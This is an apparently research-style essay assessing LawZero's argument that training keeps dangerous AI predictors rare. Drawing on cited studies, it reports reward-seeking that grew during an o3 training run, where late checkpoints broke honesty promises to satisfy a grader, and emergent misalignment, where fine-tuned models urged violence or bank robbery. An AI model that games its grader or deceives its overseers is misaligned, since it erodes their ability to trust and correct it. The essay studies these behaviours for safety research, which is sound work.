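The gas has to start in an exceptional state, whereas developers normally start a network from a typical draw of its initialization distribution. The network's starting state must not be exceptional in a harmful way.

In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020) trained image classifiers on random labels, then used the resulting weights as the starting point for training on the correct labels. With plain stochastic gradient descent, which follows the gradient on small random samples of examples, the networks fit the correct labels but did poorly on new images. Networks trained on the same correctly labeled data from the usual random start did much better on new images.

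The bad start resembles Loschmidt's reversed gas in that somebody has to prepare it carefully, and random initialization would almost never produce it. It is also fragile in one respect, since the random-label training did no lasting harm when Liu and his coauthors added explicit regularization, which penalizes complicated networks however well they fit the data. Without regularization, ordinary training did not undo the harm.

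The experiment measured accuracy on images, not dangerous behaviour. It still shows that the data, the architecture and the training method together do not determine how a network will generalize, since all three were the same for both starting points. Developers often begin with a network that somebody else has trained, and in that case they cannot rely on a claim about random starting weights. LawZero's theorem would need a new value of R_shell for the actual starting distribution. LawZero plans to avoid this complication by training its predictor from scratch.

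### LawZero's consequence shuffling

LawZero uses a symmetry for the opposite purpose, to argue that training will not push a predictor towards any particular future. Bengio and colleagues consider every *consequence shuffle*, which is a rearrangement of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probabilities. For example, a shuffle might swap heads and tails in every future coin toss.

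A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers don't change when we apply a shuffle to both parts of a query. The honest posterior has this property because it depends only on the prior and past data, and a shuffle changes neither. A randomly initialized network almost certainly lacks it. Bengio and colleagues therefore place the requirement on training rather than on the initial network. Training must treat a predictor and its shuffled version alike, which is the second of the two conditions under which pairs survive training.

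Their main example is a number that goes up or down by one at each step. The predictor publishes a probability that the next step will be up, and its forecast is self-fulfilling because the true probability becomes whatever it published, within limits of 1/4 and 3/4. The predictor could therefore hold the number near 10 by publishing 3/4 when the number is below 10, 1/4 when it is above, and 1/2 when it is at 10. In the long run, the number would spend about 93% of its time within two steps of 10, and every forecast would have been correct.

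The shuffle in this example swaps up and down. A predictor that is invariant under it must push as hard away from zero at −5 as it does at 5. Steering to 10 breaks this rule because it requires an upward push at both points, which is away from zero at 5 but towards zero at −5. Bengio and colleagues point out that steering to zero is still allowed, since it pushes towards zero equally on both sides.

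The rule also allows a predictor to steer the number to 10 from any positive value and to −10 from any negative one. If the number starts at zero with a forecast of 1/2, it is certain to reach either 10 or −10, with equal probability.

Bengio and colleagues note that the protection depends on how many separate, equivalent versions of an outcome the shuffles can produce, but they don't analyse this further. The calculation that follows is therefore not theirs. Suppose k outcomes exclude one another, and shuffles can turn any of them into any other. If the whole process is symmetric, all k have the same probability. These probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so

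probability of steering to one named outcome ≤ 1/k.

The probability of steering to some outcome on the list can still be one.

In a second example from Bengio and colleagues, the number moves around a ring, like an hour hand that starts at a random position and can step either way between 12 positions. An invariant predictor must publish the same forecast at every position, so it cannot hold the hand at three o'clock or anywhere else. But the symmetry requirement applies to training, not to the finished predictor. A symmetric training process could produce 12 kinds of predictor with equal probability, each of which holds the hand near a different hour. A developer would then have a one-in-12 chance of getting a predictor that steers to three o'clock, and would be certain to get one that steers somewhere. To rule this out, LawZero has to rely on its other claims, that training approaches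 the honest posterior and that steering predictors are rare along the way.

The bound also assumes that the initialization distribution is symmetric. If it isn't, training can preserve a preference that was there from the start. Bengio and colleagues count any such preference under initialization distortion, the K_B^μ term in their four-term bound.

Many harms would occur under any outcome on the list, not just one. One example from Bengio and colleagues is a concentration of resources in a single actor, who could be anyone. If 50 companies had equivalent prospects, symmetry would limit the chance of steering resources to a particular company to 2%, but it would not limit the chance that one of the 50 ends up with them. Real companies also differ in ways that the past already reveals, so a shuffle that swaps them may not exist.

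Even for a single named outcome, symmetry can't push the bound, 1/k, below the probability that the honest posterior gives that outcome. Shuffles preserve probability, so if the outcome has a probability of 1%, every equivalent version of it also has 1%. At most 100 versions can be mutually exclusive, so the bound can't fall below 1%.

A much less probable harm can have many more versions, and we can often construct them in theory by rearranging future coin tosses. But invariance constrains a predictor only on versions that its queries can describe, and queries have a maximum length. The event that people can no longer shut the system down has no obvious equivalent that a short query could describe.

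## Whether training keeps rare networks rare

Symmetry restricts how training can treat equivalent outcomes, but it does not show that dangerous networks stay rare. Premise 3 requires a cap on enrichment, and the simplest cap to reason about is a limit on how strongly training can favour any individual network.

### The density-ratio inequality

Let r(θ) be the density ratio of a network with weights θ, meaning how many times more probable training makes that network than the initialization distribution does. If r never exceeds C, then for every set A of networks

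ν(A) = ∫_A r dμ ≤ C × ∫_A dμ = C × μ(A).

With finitely many networks, the integral is a sum. Each network in A contributes r times its starting probability, which is at most C times that probability, so the total for A is at most C × μ(A).

Dividing the first equality by μ(A) shows that the enrichment of A is exactly the average of r over A, which is more informative than the cap. Suppose training makes one in every 10,000 dangerous networks a thousand times as probable, and the rest half as probable. The average is about 0.6, so the dangerous set as a whole becomes rarer.

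No useful value of C holds across the whole space of networks. If one random network in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ reaches some level of accuracy, and training nearly always reaches it, then training has made accurate networks nearly 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as common. C must be at least that large, and a cap of that size allows almost any rare set to become common.

### How training overcomes the odds in Go

Bengio's Go example shows that rarity gives little protection once training selects for something. A player who moves at random has a 10⁻²⁰⁰ chance of winning. If we draw random players and keep only the winners, each winning player becomes 10²⁰⁰ times as probable. This takes about 664 bits of selection (the base-2 logarithm of 10²⁰⁰), where each bit halves the set of candidates. Bengio uses the same logarithm to score how agentic a system is.

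Training can easily supply the 664 bits of selection that Bengio's example requires. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started with random weights and played 4.9 million games against itself over three days. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Each game's result can provide up to one bit, so the self-play results alone could have provided more than 7,000 times as many bits as the example requires.

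But the learner has to get the bits in a form it can use. Suppose it must find the one good move out of 100 at each of 100 points. It needs at most 10,000 attempts if it finds out after each one whether that move was good, but around 10²⁰⁰ if it finds out only whether all 100 moves were good. Self-play avoids the second situation because a weak player faces an equally weak opponent, so any small improvement wins it a few more games.

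Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, makes a similar point about biology. Creationists calculate how improbable it is for a working protein to assemble by chance, and leave out the incremental steps. Gyges compares this to concluding that nobody can live a mile away because nobody has legs a mile long. The proteins for seeing red and green are about 96% similar, so a few changes can turn one into the other. Gyges is criticizing predictions of AI doom, but the criticism applies equally to a safety argument that relies on rarity alone. In both cases, the criticism assumes that the intermediate steps are beneficial.

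### What Bengio's reply requires

Bengio and colleagues reply that their training gives no such reward for steps towards danger. They compare a dangerous predictor to a needle in a haystack, which a search can find reliably only with "a signal of proximity". A Go program gets this signal from winning and losing. LawZero's design does not reward a predictor when its errors happen to fit together into a harmful plan.

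The reply doesn't require danger to be unrelated to everything that training favours. Within a loss band B, write r_B for the density ratio between the networks that training puts there and the initial networks there. The enrichment of the dangerous set is then

ν(D | B) / μ(D | B) = 1 + Cov(r_B, 1_D) / μ(D | B),

where 1_D equals one for a dangerous network and zero for a safe one, and Cov is the covariance under the initialization distribution within the band. If training's preferences are uncorrelated with danger, the share of dangerous networks stays the same.

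Suppose a tenth of the networks in a band lie in flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss, and training makes these networks five times as probable. The others must become about 0.56 times as probable to compensate. If a tenth of the dangerous networks are also in flat regions, their share doesn't change. If 80% of them are, their share is multiplied by 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0.56, or about 4.1, even though nothing in training rewarded danger.

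The theorem compares only networks with similar loss, so C_bad, the cap on enrichment within a band, does not capture a correlation between danger and low loss itself. For example, the dangerous share might be one in a trillion at initialization and one in a thousand among accurate networks. Training that moved every network to low loss, without favoring any networks within a band, would then produce a dangerous one in every thousand runs. C_bad would be one, but R_shell, the largest dangerous share in any band, would be at least one in a thousand.

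Bengio and colleagues expect the correlation to help their case eventually, since a dangerous predictor has to misjudge many safety questions and those errors raise the loss. But a predictor needs some competence before its errors can form a workable plan, so the dangerous share could rise early in training and fall later. For the reply to work, dangerous networks must therefore be rare even in the band where they are most common, and the features that training responds to within a band must be weak predictors of which networks are dangerous.

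### How improbable a trained network is

Training can produce networks that are rare among random initializations, and *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates how rare one such network is. The network is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. The paper estimates the chance that a random draw from its initialization distribution would behave almost exactly like the trained model. To count, the draw's next-word probabilities must differ from the trained model's by less than 0.01 nats on average, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The average was taken over 20 passages containing 10,926 tokens in total.

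Scherlis and Belrose estimated the size of the region of similar networks by moving away from the trained weights in a random direction until the predictions had changed too much, then recording the distance. They repeated this for many directions. In a space of n dimensions, the region's volume is proportional to the average of the nth power of the distance. Because the initial weights are drawn from a bell curve rather than a uniform distribution, they also weighted each part of the region by its probability at initialization.

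The estimated chance of drawing such a network is about one in 10^(360,000,000). The exact tolerance makes little difference to the exponent. Allowing ten times as much change in the predictions would multiply the volume by around 10^(15,500,000), which would shrink the exponent by only 4%.

The true probability is likely higher, because this method tends to understate volume. With 31 million dimensions, a direction in which the region extends 1% further counts for about 10^(134,000) times as much in the average. A few rare directions therefore determine the answer, and a random sample will almost certainly miss them. The estimator is technically unbiased, but Scherlis and Belrose found that in practice its simplest version gives estimates millions of orders of magnitude too small.

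They reduced the problem by sampling flatter directions more often, using statistics that Adam, a popular training algorithm, already collects. The corrected estimates were larger, which suggests they are more accurate, since an unbiased estimate of a positive quantity has at most a one-in-1,000 chance of being 1,000 times too big. They still don't know how close the estimates are to the true values. Their figure for Pythia is about 39 bits per weight, although a computer can store each weight in 32. Either the probability estimate is still far too low, or the initialization distribution is a very inefficient way to describe trained weights.

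The figure is the chance of drawing one particular trained model, not the chance of drawing any model that predicts text equally well. Every training run ends somewhere, just as every series of coin tosses produces some string, and any small region of a space with 31 million dimensions has a minute probability. Pythia does predict text far better than random networks do, and this, rather than the low probability, shows that training has selected something. It is therefore unwise to rely on any argument of the form "this network is too improbable for training to reach".

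In a second experiment, Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. For one, they added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate "poison" set of images. Both networks did well on their ordinary training images, but the poisoned one generalized badly. Its region was smaller than the normal network's, even though they measured both regions on images from outside the poison set.

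For much of training, the poisoned network had the larger region, probably because the extra term was holding back its learning. Its region became smaller than the normal network's only at around 30,000 steps, just as the losses on the poison images and on ordinary held-out images were diverging sharply.

If ordinary training favours large regions, this helps explain why it seldom produces networks that generalize this badly. But the experiment compares the sizes of two individual regions, and each kind's share of the total also depends on how many regions of that kind exist. If regions of the poisoned kind were 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times smaller but 10²⁰⁰⁰ times as numerous, they would make up nearly all of the total.

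Scherlis and Belrose also produced a poisoned network by adding a term to the loss, even though it occupied a smaller region. Training can therefore reach a network that has a low probability at initialization, but a low share among networks of similar loss could still matter when nothing in training favors the rare ones.

### Does training sample in proportion to volume?

According to the *volume hypothesis*, the networks that training produces depend mainly on the loss and on how much of weight space each kind of network occupies. The strong version holds that training draws a network with probability proportional to

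ρ(θ) × exp(−L(θ)),

where ρ is the initialization density and L is the total loss over all training examples.

If this were true, LawZero would have its cap on enrichment. The factor exp(−L) varies by at most exp(Δ) within a loss band of width Δ, so C_bad could be at most exp(Δ), which is about one if the band is narrow enough. But the band would have to be very narrow, because L is the loss summed over all examples. With a million examples, a difference of 0.00001 in the average loss gives a Δ of 10 and a cap of about 22,000.

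Early evidence came from small networks. Mingard and colleagues trained networks repeatedly and compared how often training produced each function with how probable that function was among random networks that fit the same examples. The two probabilities agreed well for many of the functions they tested. Chiang and colleagues (2023) replaced gradient descent with "Guess & Check", a method that draws random weights until a network fits the training data. Scherlis and Belrose report that, on very simple tasks, the resulting networks generalized about as well as networks from ordinary training.

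Buzaglo and colleagues (2024) gave a theoretical reason for this. They proved that typical *interpolating* networks, meaning random networks that happen to get every training example right, generalize well if a much smaller network could have produced the correct labels. The number of examples required depends mainly on the complexity of the small network, not on the size of the large one.

A simplified version of the reasoning uses only shares. Suppose a fraction p of random networks computes the correct function. These always fit the training data. A network that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of inputs fits N random examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. On average over possible training sets, the share of such bad networks among those that fit is therefore at most

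(1 − ε)ᴺ / p.

If p is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ and ε is 1%, then 100,000 examples bring this below 10⁻¹³⁵. The correct function can be extremely rare at initialization and still account for nearly all the networks that fit the data, because the examples rule out the alternatives.

The same formula shows why good generalization may not be enough for safety. Training examples provide very little evidence about inputs that almost never appear among them. If the dangerous networks go wrong on only one input in a million, the bound doesn't fall below one until N is around 690 million.

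In 2024, Amit Peleg and Matthias Hein reported evidence that volume alone does not explain how well trained networks generalize. They compared randomly drawn networks with networks trained by stochastic gradient descent, all of which fit the same small training sets. Making the networks wider improved generalization for gradient descent but not for random draws, so the benefit must have come from the training method. Making them deeper worsened generalization similarly for both, which suggests that the architecture was responsible.

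Scherlis and Belrose themselves think the strong hypothesis is probably false for real networks, partly because gradient descent settles too quickly along steep directions. In a valley that is 100 times as curved in one direction as in another, a sampler that followed the formula above would spread out about ten times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. But gradient descent shrinks the spread exponentially, at a rate proportional to the curvature. By the time the spread in the flat direction has shrunk by 10%, it is about 34,000 times as wide as the spread in the steep direction.

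They consider a weaker version more realistic, in which volume determines how often training ends up in each *basin*, or separate low-loss region, but not where in the basin it stops. The safety argument would then depend heavily on whether dangerous and safe networks lie in different basins. If they share one, the weaker hypothesis puts no limit on how strongly training might favour the dangerous ones.

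Adding the right kind of noise to each training step would make the strong version true in principle, but according to Scherlis and Belrose, training this way would take unrealistically long to reach the right distribution. Bengio and colleagues mention noise as a possible way to dilute accidental concentration on dangerous predictors, though they haven't worked out its effect on C_bad.

### How far results from small networks reach

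Direct tests of the volume hypothesis quickly become impossible as tasks get harder. If a random network had an independent one-half chance of getting each label right, Guess & Check would need to draw about a million networks to fit 20 examples and about 10³⁰ to fit 100. In practice, random networks tend to compute simple functions, so easy tasks take fewer draws, but finding a language model this way would still take far too many.

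The small experiments also measure the wrong part of the distribution for a safety argument, because they compare functions that turn up often enough to count. Suppose one network in a billion by volume is dangerous, and training raises the share to one in ten million. Dangerous networks would then be a hundred times more common, but a million training runs would have only about a 10% chance of producing even one. Mingard and colleagues also compared functions only on test inputs, so they would have treated two networks that differed only on some rare dangerous input as the same.

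Larger models are usually trained with Adam or a similar adaptive method. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that volume in weight space predicts the results of these methods less well than those of plain gradient descent. Architectures give simple functions a disproportionately large share of weight space, and adaptive methods partly counteract this by adjusting each weight's step size to how strongly that weight affects the loss. This may be why they often generalize somewhat worse than plain gradient descent.

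The learned policies may still develop from simple to complex. In a small grid world, *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) found that agents moved in sudden stages from simple policies that performed poorly to more complex ones that performed better. A preference for simplicity in a grid world doesn't show whether the simplest successful policy for a language model is safe.

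### When training rewards a trait, or something that travels with it

Reinforcement learning gives a system feedback on the effects of its outputs, which is the signal that LawZero's design withholds. The *Price equation*, which the geneticist George Price published in 1970 to describe natural selection, shows what such feedback does to a trait. Let s be one for answers that have the trait and zero for the others, and let r be the factor by which a training step changes an answer's probability. The trait's share of answers then changes by

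Δs̄ = Cov(r, s).

This is the enrichment formula again, applied to answers instead of networks. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in answers that score well for some other reason, even if nobody meant to reward it.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a policy that chooses from a fixed list of answers to each prompt. The policy learns through GRPO, a method that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. The reward depends on a hidden quality of the answer. Across the experiments, the reward rule stays the same and only the relation between quality and the trait varies. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became less common. The paper then tests how well the equation tracks traits in small language models.

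Repeated selection quickly makes a rare trait common, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the trait's initial rarity. Suppose 1% of answers flatter the grader, and each round of training multiplies the odds of flattery by 1.1. After 100 rounds, more than 99% of answers flatter the grader. If flattery had started in one in a billion answers, it would have taken about 217 rounds to reach half of them.

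An important exception is that reinforcement learning can reward only answers that the model produces. An answer with a probability of one in a billion will probably never appear in a million samples, so its rarity does protect us unless training on other answers makes it more likely. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a related "rich-get-richer" effect, in which the model's behaviour before reinforcement learning strongly influences its behaviour afterwards.

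The trait that worries researchers most is *reward-seeking*, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that, even when its developers want something else. *Physics of RL* uses a simple mathematical model to study when this strategy comes to dominate. Reward-seeking can earn reward in every training environment, while a trick specific to one environment earns reward only there. In the model, reward-seeking can therefore start from a very low probability and still dominate if the training environments are diverse enough. The boundary between the conditions where it dominates and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, so multiplying the diversity by a roughly constant factor can offset each tenfold drop in the starting probability.

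*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) turns such reasoning into a general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures each training pressure that makes a trait more or less common, and the team checked it on several reinforcement-learning setups.

### Reward-seeking in a real training run

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that follows its grader and one that follows its developers act identically as long as the same behavior satisfies both. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two cases by training two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these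 preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If each copy wrote in the style that the grader in its documents preferred, the model was following the grader.

The documents set the grader's preference against the users' preference, which rules out the explanation that the model changed its style to please users. If the documents had described only the grader's preference, the model might have concluded that users probably want the same thing. The documents also never described how AI models behave, so the model had no example to imitate.

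Højmark and colleagues first tested the method on versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified which of the three each version had been trained to please.

They then used it on successive checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations, rose during the run. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the results changed comparatively little. This suggests that training made the model more responsive to graders in particular, although the strength of the trend varied between evaluations.

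Another test examined the model's honesty. The model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it did.

| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards completing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Changing what the grader supposedly rewarded multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. When the grader seemed to reward honesty, the late checkpoint was more honest than the early one, so an ordinary honesty test could have made the late checkpoint look safer.

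The absolute rates should be interpreted with some caution, because at the early checkpoint both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its previous level. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about promises and honesty made the model more honest in general.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Swapping the grader's preference changed behaviour by an average of 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 points in a version trained to exploit flaws in its tests.

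These results come from one family of models and one o3 training run, so we can't use them to estimate what share of training runs would produce a reward-seeker. They do show that a trait can grow stronger during training without anyone intending it. More varied training tasks may not remove it, because a reward-seeker that correctly anticipates its grader will score well on those too.

LawZero's scheme excludes this kind of training, but the Price equation still applies, because training a predictor also favours some networks over others. If a tendency to underestimate certain risks were correlated with accuracy elsewhere, it could spread without any reward for causing harm. Researchers could test for this by measuring the tendency in networks with similar loss and checking whether training makes it more common.

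## Whether dangerous errors are independent

LawZero gets the smallest figures in its argument by multiplying the probabilities of separate errors, which gives the right answer only if the errors are independent. They may not be, because a predictor that tends to underestimate one kind of risk will make many errors in the same direction.

### Where 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ comes from

In the mental-health chatbot example from Bengio and colleagues, the predictor acts as the guardrail. To do severe damage to 100 healthy users, the chatbot has to wear each of them down over 100 risky messages, and the guardrail has to judge every message safe. That makes 10,000 errors. Suppose that within a loss band, one predictor in 100 makes any particular one of these errors. If the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make them all is

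0.01¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

Bengio and colleagues call this a heuristic, say the 1 in 100 figure is illustrative, and note that their theorem does not assume independence. But if the errors aren't independent, we lose the main reason to think that R_shell, the largest dangerous share in any loss band, is astronomically small.

The exact rule for combining probabilities is

P(all errors) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × P(E₃ given E₁ and E₂) × …

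If the errors are independent, we can replace every factor with 0.01. But a predictor that has already passed 5,000 manipulative messages is probably much more likely than average to pass the next one. If the first three factors were 0.01 and the rest were 0.9999, the product would be about 4 in 10 million.

### What a shared cause does to the figure

Keep each error at 1 in 100, but suppose that one predictor in 1,000 has a flaw that produces all 10,000 errors. The other predictors then make each error with a probability r that satisfies

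0.001 + 0.999 × r = 0.01,

so r is about 0.009. The share of predictors that make every error is

0.001 + 0.999 × r¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.001.

The second term is smaller than 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰, so the answer is 1 in 1,000.

Such a flaw can be very hard to detect by studying the errors one or two at a time. In this example, the correlation between any two errors is only about 0.1. If one predictor in a million had the flaw, those predictors would still make all 10,000 errors, but the correlation would be about 0.0001. Detecting a correlation that small in a single pair of errors would take hundreds of millions of predictors.

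More generally, let q be the share of predictors that have some flaw F. Then

P(all errors) ≥ q × P(all errors given F).

The last factor gives LawZero's argument some support, because a harm that requires every error also requires a very reliable flaw. If the flaw makes each error 99.9% likely, independently of the others, a predictor with the flaw has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of making all 10,000 errors. If it makes each error 90% likely, the probability is around 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. But many harms probably don't require every error. If half of the messages would do enough damage, a predictor with the 90% flaw is practically certain to cause the harm. If the errors were instead fully independent, each with a probability of 1 in 100, the probability of making at least half of them would be below 10⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰.

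Several flaws might each account for some of the errors. If the harm needs all of them and they occur independently, we multiply the probabilities of the flaws:

| What produces the 10,000 errors | Approximate share of predictors that make them all |
|---|---|
| 10,000 separate causes, each present in 1 predictor in 100 | 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰ |
| 100 causes, each present in 1 in 100 | 10⁻²⁰⁰ |
| 5 causes, each present in 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻¹⁵ |
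| 1 cause, present in 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻³ |

The exponent depends on the number of independent causes, not the number of errors. Bengio and colleagues likewise define their harm dimension m as the effective number of independent deviations that must occur together. For the chatbot, m could be anything from one to 10,000, and we can't tell which by counting messages. The one-weight network described earlier is an extreme case, since a single number determined all 100 of its answers.

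### Narrow training with broad effects

Experiments on language models show that a narrow change in training can alter behaviour on many unrelated subjects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* OpenAI's GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model a little further on a small dataset, in this case 6,000 examples of code with security holes. The resulting model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it recommended violence as a way to make quick money. Researchers call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

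*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the original rates of misaligned answers were 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that Betley's team had preregistered. In a control, Betley's team presented the same insecure code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so the code alone did not cause it.

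In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. For each field they generated 6,000 requests, then fine-tuned some copies of GPT-4o on correct answers and others on incorrect ones. Only the copies trained on incorrect answers became broadly misaligned. For example, when a user needed money, a copy trained on bad car advice told them to rob a bank.

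Wang and colleagues got the same effect from reinforcement learning with a grader that rewarded wrong answers. A grader's score carries much less information than a written example, so the scores are unlikely to have given the model a new character. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already had a representation of broad misalignment and training only had to strengthen it.

### How small a change is enough

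Researchers then looked for the smallest change that would produce the effect. Wang and colleagues report that Turner and colleagues (2025) reduced it to a *rank-1* change to a single weight matrix, one of the grids of numbers that make up a network. A rank-1 change is made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. A 5,120 by 5,120 grid has about 26 million entries, but a rank-1 change to it can be specified with 10,240 numbers. Some of Turner and colleagues' models, with as few as 14 billion weights, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and stayed coherent 99% of the time.

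Training on different data also seems to affect the same internal mechanisms. Soligo and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different datasets converge on similar directions in their *activations*, the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Wang and colleagues searched 2.1 million features of GPT-4o's activations and found one that responds to speech by morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original model misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned ones. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did much the same in four open-weight models, producing misalignment rates of up to 62% by strengthening one feature at a time. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three separately fine-tuned versions of one model and finds that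 they share three of their five most influential attention heads, which pass information between words.

Nadaf tested whether the shared directions are necessary for broad misalignment. He recorded the activations of the open-weight model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as it read identical text attributed to a reckless speaker and then to a cautious one. From the differences, he identified a few directions in the 5,120-dimensional activation space that were largely the same across four subjects. He then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while blocking those directions. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking an equal number of random directions had no effect. However, the block also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the experiment doesn't show that a model could learn to do so without becoming broadly misaligned.

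Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the two lessons more directly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo, Turner and colleagues found general misalignment much easier to reach than narrow misalignment, by measures of efficiency and stability. If this holds widely, it is a problem for premise 3. When a coordinated set of errors and an isolated error fit the training data equally well, training may tend to produce the coordinated set because it is easier to learn.

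Zhang and colleagues looked for exceptions by fine-tuning a 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule produced a meaningfully better-aligned model at an equal or lower training loss. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing models within a loss band, but every run started from the same trained model and used the same kind of bad data.

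### An estimate of the number of causes

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much different kinds of misbehaviour change together. The researchers fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and scored eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy, discrimination and help with dangerous weapons. They left out test questions on the same subject as the training data. On their scale, zero means no change and one means the worst possible rate. The average change was 0.233 for the harmful datasets and −0.023 for matched harmless ones.

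To estimate how many independent ways the behaviours vary, they split the variation into eight components. If the components account for shares f₁ to f₈ of the total, the effective number of dimensions is

1 / (f₁² + f₂² + … + f₈²).

This equals eight if the components contribute equally and one if a single component accounts for all the variation. The result was 1.63, compared with 7.38 when they shuffled the data to break any connection between behaviours. One component, which raised all eight behaviours together, accounted for 77.5% of the variation. Most of the rest came from deception and weapons, which varied partly independently of the other behaviours.

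We can't use 1.63 as m in LawZero's formula. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating it, so the figure mostly reflects differences between models. It shows that a model that shifts a lot on one behaviour usually shifts a lot on the others. It doesn't measure how errors vary among predictors that share a design and have nearly the same loss.

### Where the effect fails to appear

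Emergent misalignment is less universal than the early results suggested. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, reproduced it in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open models on insecure code, with secure code as a control and two random seeds. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned with both seeds. In the runs that produced misalignment, the model had learned an average of 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared, so stopping early would often have avoided it. This seems to conflict with the finding that the general lesson is easier to learn than the narrow one, which might lead us to expect the broad change to appear along with the narrow skill.

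Two of the newest models in the Domingues study barely changed, with Gemma-4-31B shifting by 0.079 and Qwen3.8-27B by 0.001, although the Qwen result may only mean that the fine-tuning method reaches too little of that model's unusual architecture. Nadaf's own runs on insecure code reversed the original control result. The model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, and the one trained on the educational version gave them 4.5% to 8.0% of the time.

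In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect with a rank-1 change but found it sensitive to superficial features of the data. Their misaligned models seemed to recover after only 40 safe examples, but the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones, and most of the rapid recovery disappeared when the researchers matched the lengths. The internal signs of misalignment reported in earlier work also did not consistently track the models' behaviour.

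For LawZero's argument, the positive cases matter more than the failures because the effect doesn't have to be common. If errors have a single shared cause in even a small fraction of networks, that fraction replaces 10⁻²⁰'⁰⁰⁰.

### Would LawZero's predictor have such causes?

LawZero can reasonably object to a direct comparison with these experiments, because nearly all of the misaligned models learned from bad answers. Wang and colleagues think that strengthening a villainous character made those answers more probable, which lowered the training loss, so training directly rewarded this shared cause. LawZero's predictor would have no such answers to reproduce, and a flaw that lowered its estimates of harm would raise its loss on every training question it affected.

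LawZero's way of preparing data might also help. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that put eight pieces of harmful advice into a model's prompt. About a third of the model's answers to other questions were misaligned when the advice appeared as examples of how the assistant answers, compared with about 1% when it appeared as documents. LawZero makes a similar change to its training data by recording most text as something that somebody said. The experiment involved no further training, so it is only indirect evidence about training.

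Harmless examples can also trigger misalignment. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmless statements of preference. Among coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9%) were misaligned after training on aesthetic preferences, and 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) were misaligned after training on scatological ones. Another team had found a rate of 4.0% after training on deliberately misaligned code. These models had learned to imitate human characters before fine-tuning, whereas LawZero plans to train its predictor from scratch.

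A shared flaw can arise without a villainous character or any goal. Suppose the chatbot's guardrail relies on one internal estimate of how much a long series of conversations can change a person, and this estimate is too low. The guardrail will then understate the risk of all 10,000 messages. LawZero's result leaves out one-off honest mistakes, but a shared origin coordinates the errors here, so the predictor can still count as dangerous.

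So emergent misalignment is more informative about R_shell than about C_bad. It shows that a single internal change in a trained network can alter many answers at once, which undermines the multiplication, but it doesn't show that training towards an honest target would favour harmful changes of this kind.

### Shared causes can also help

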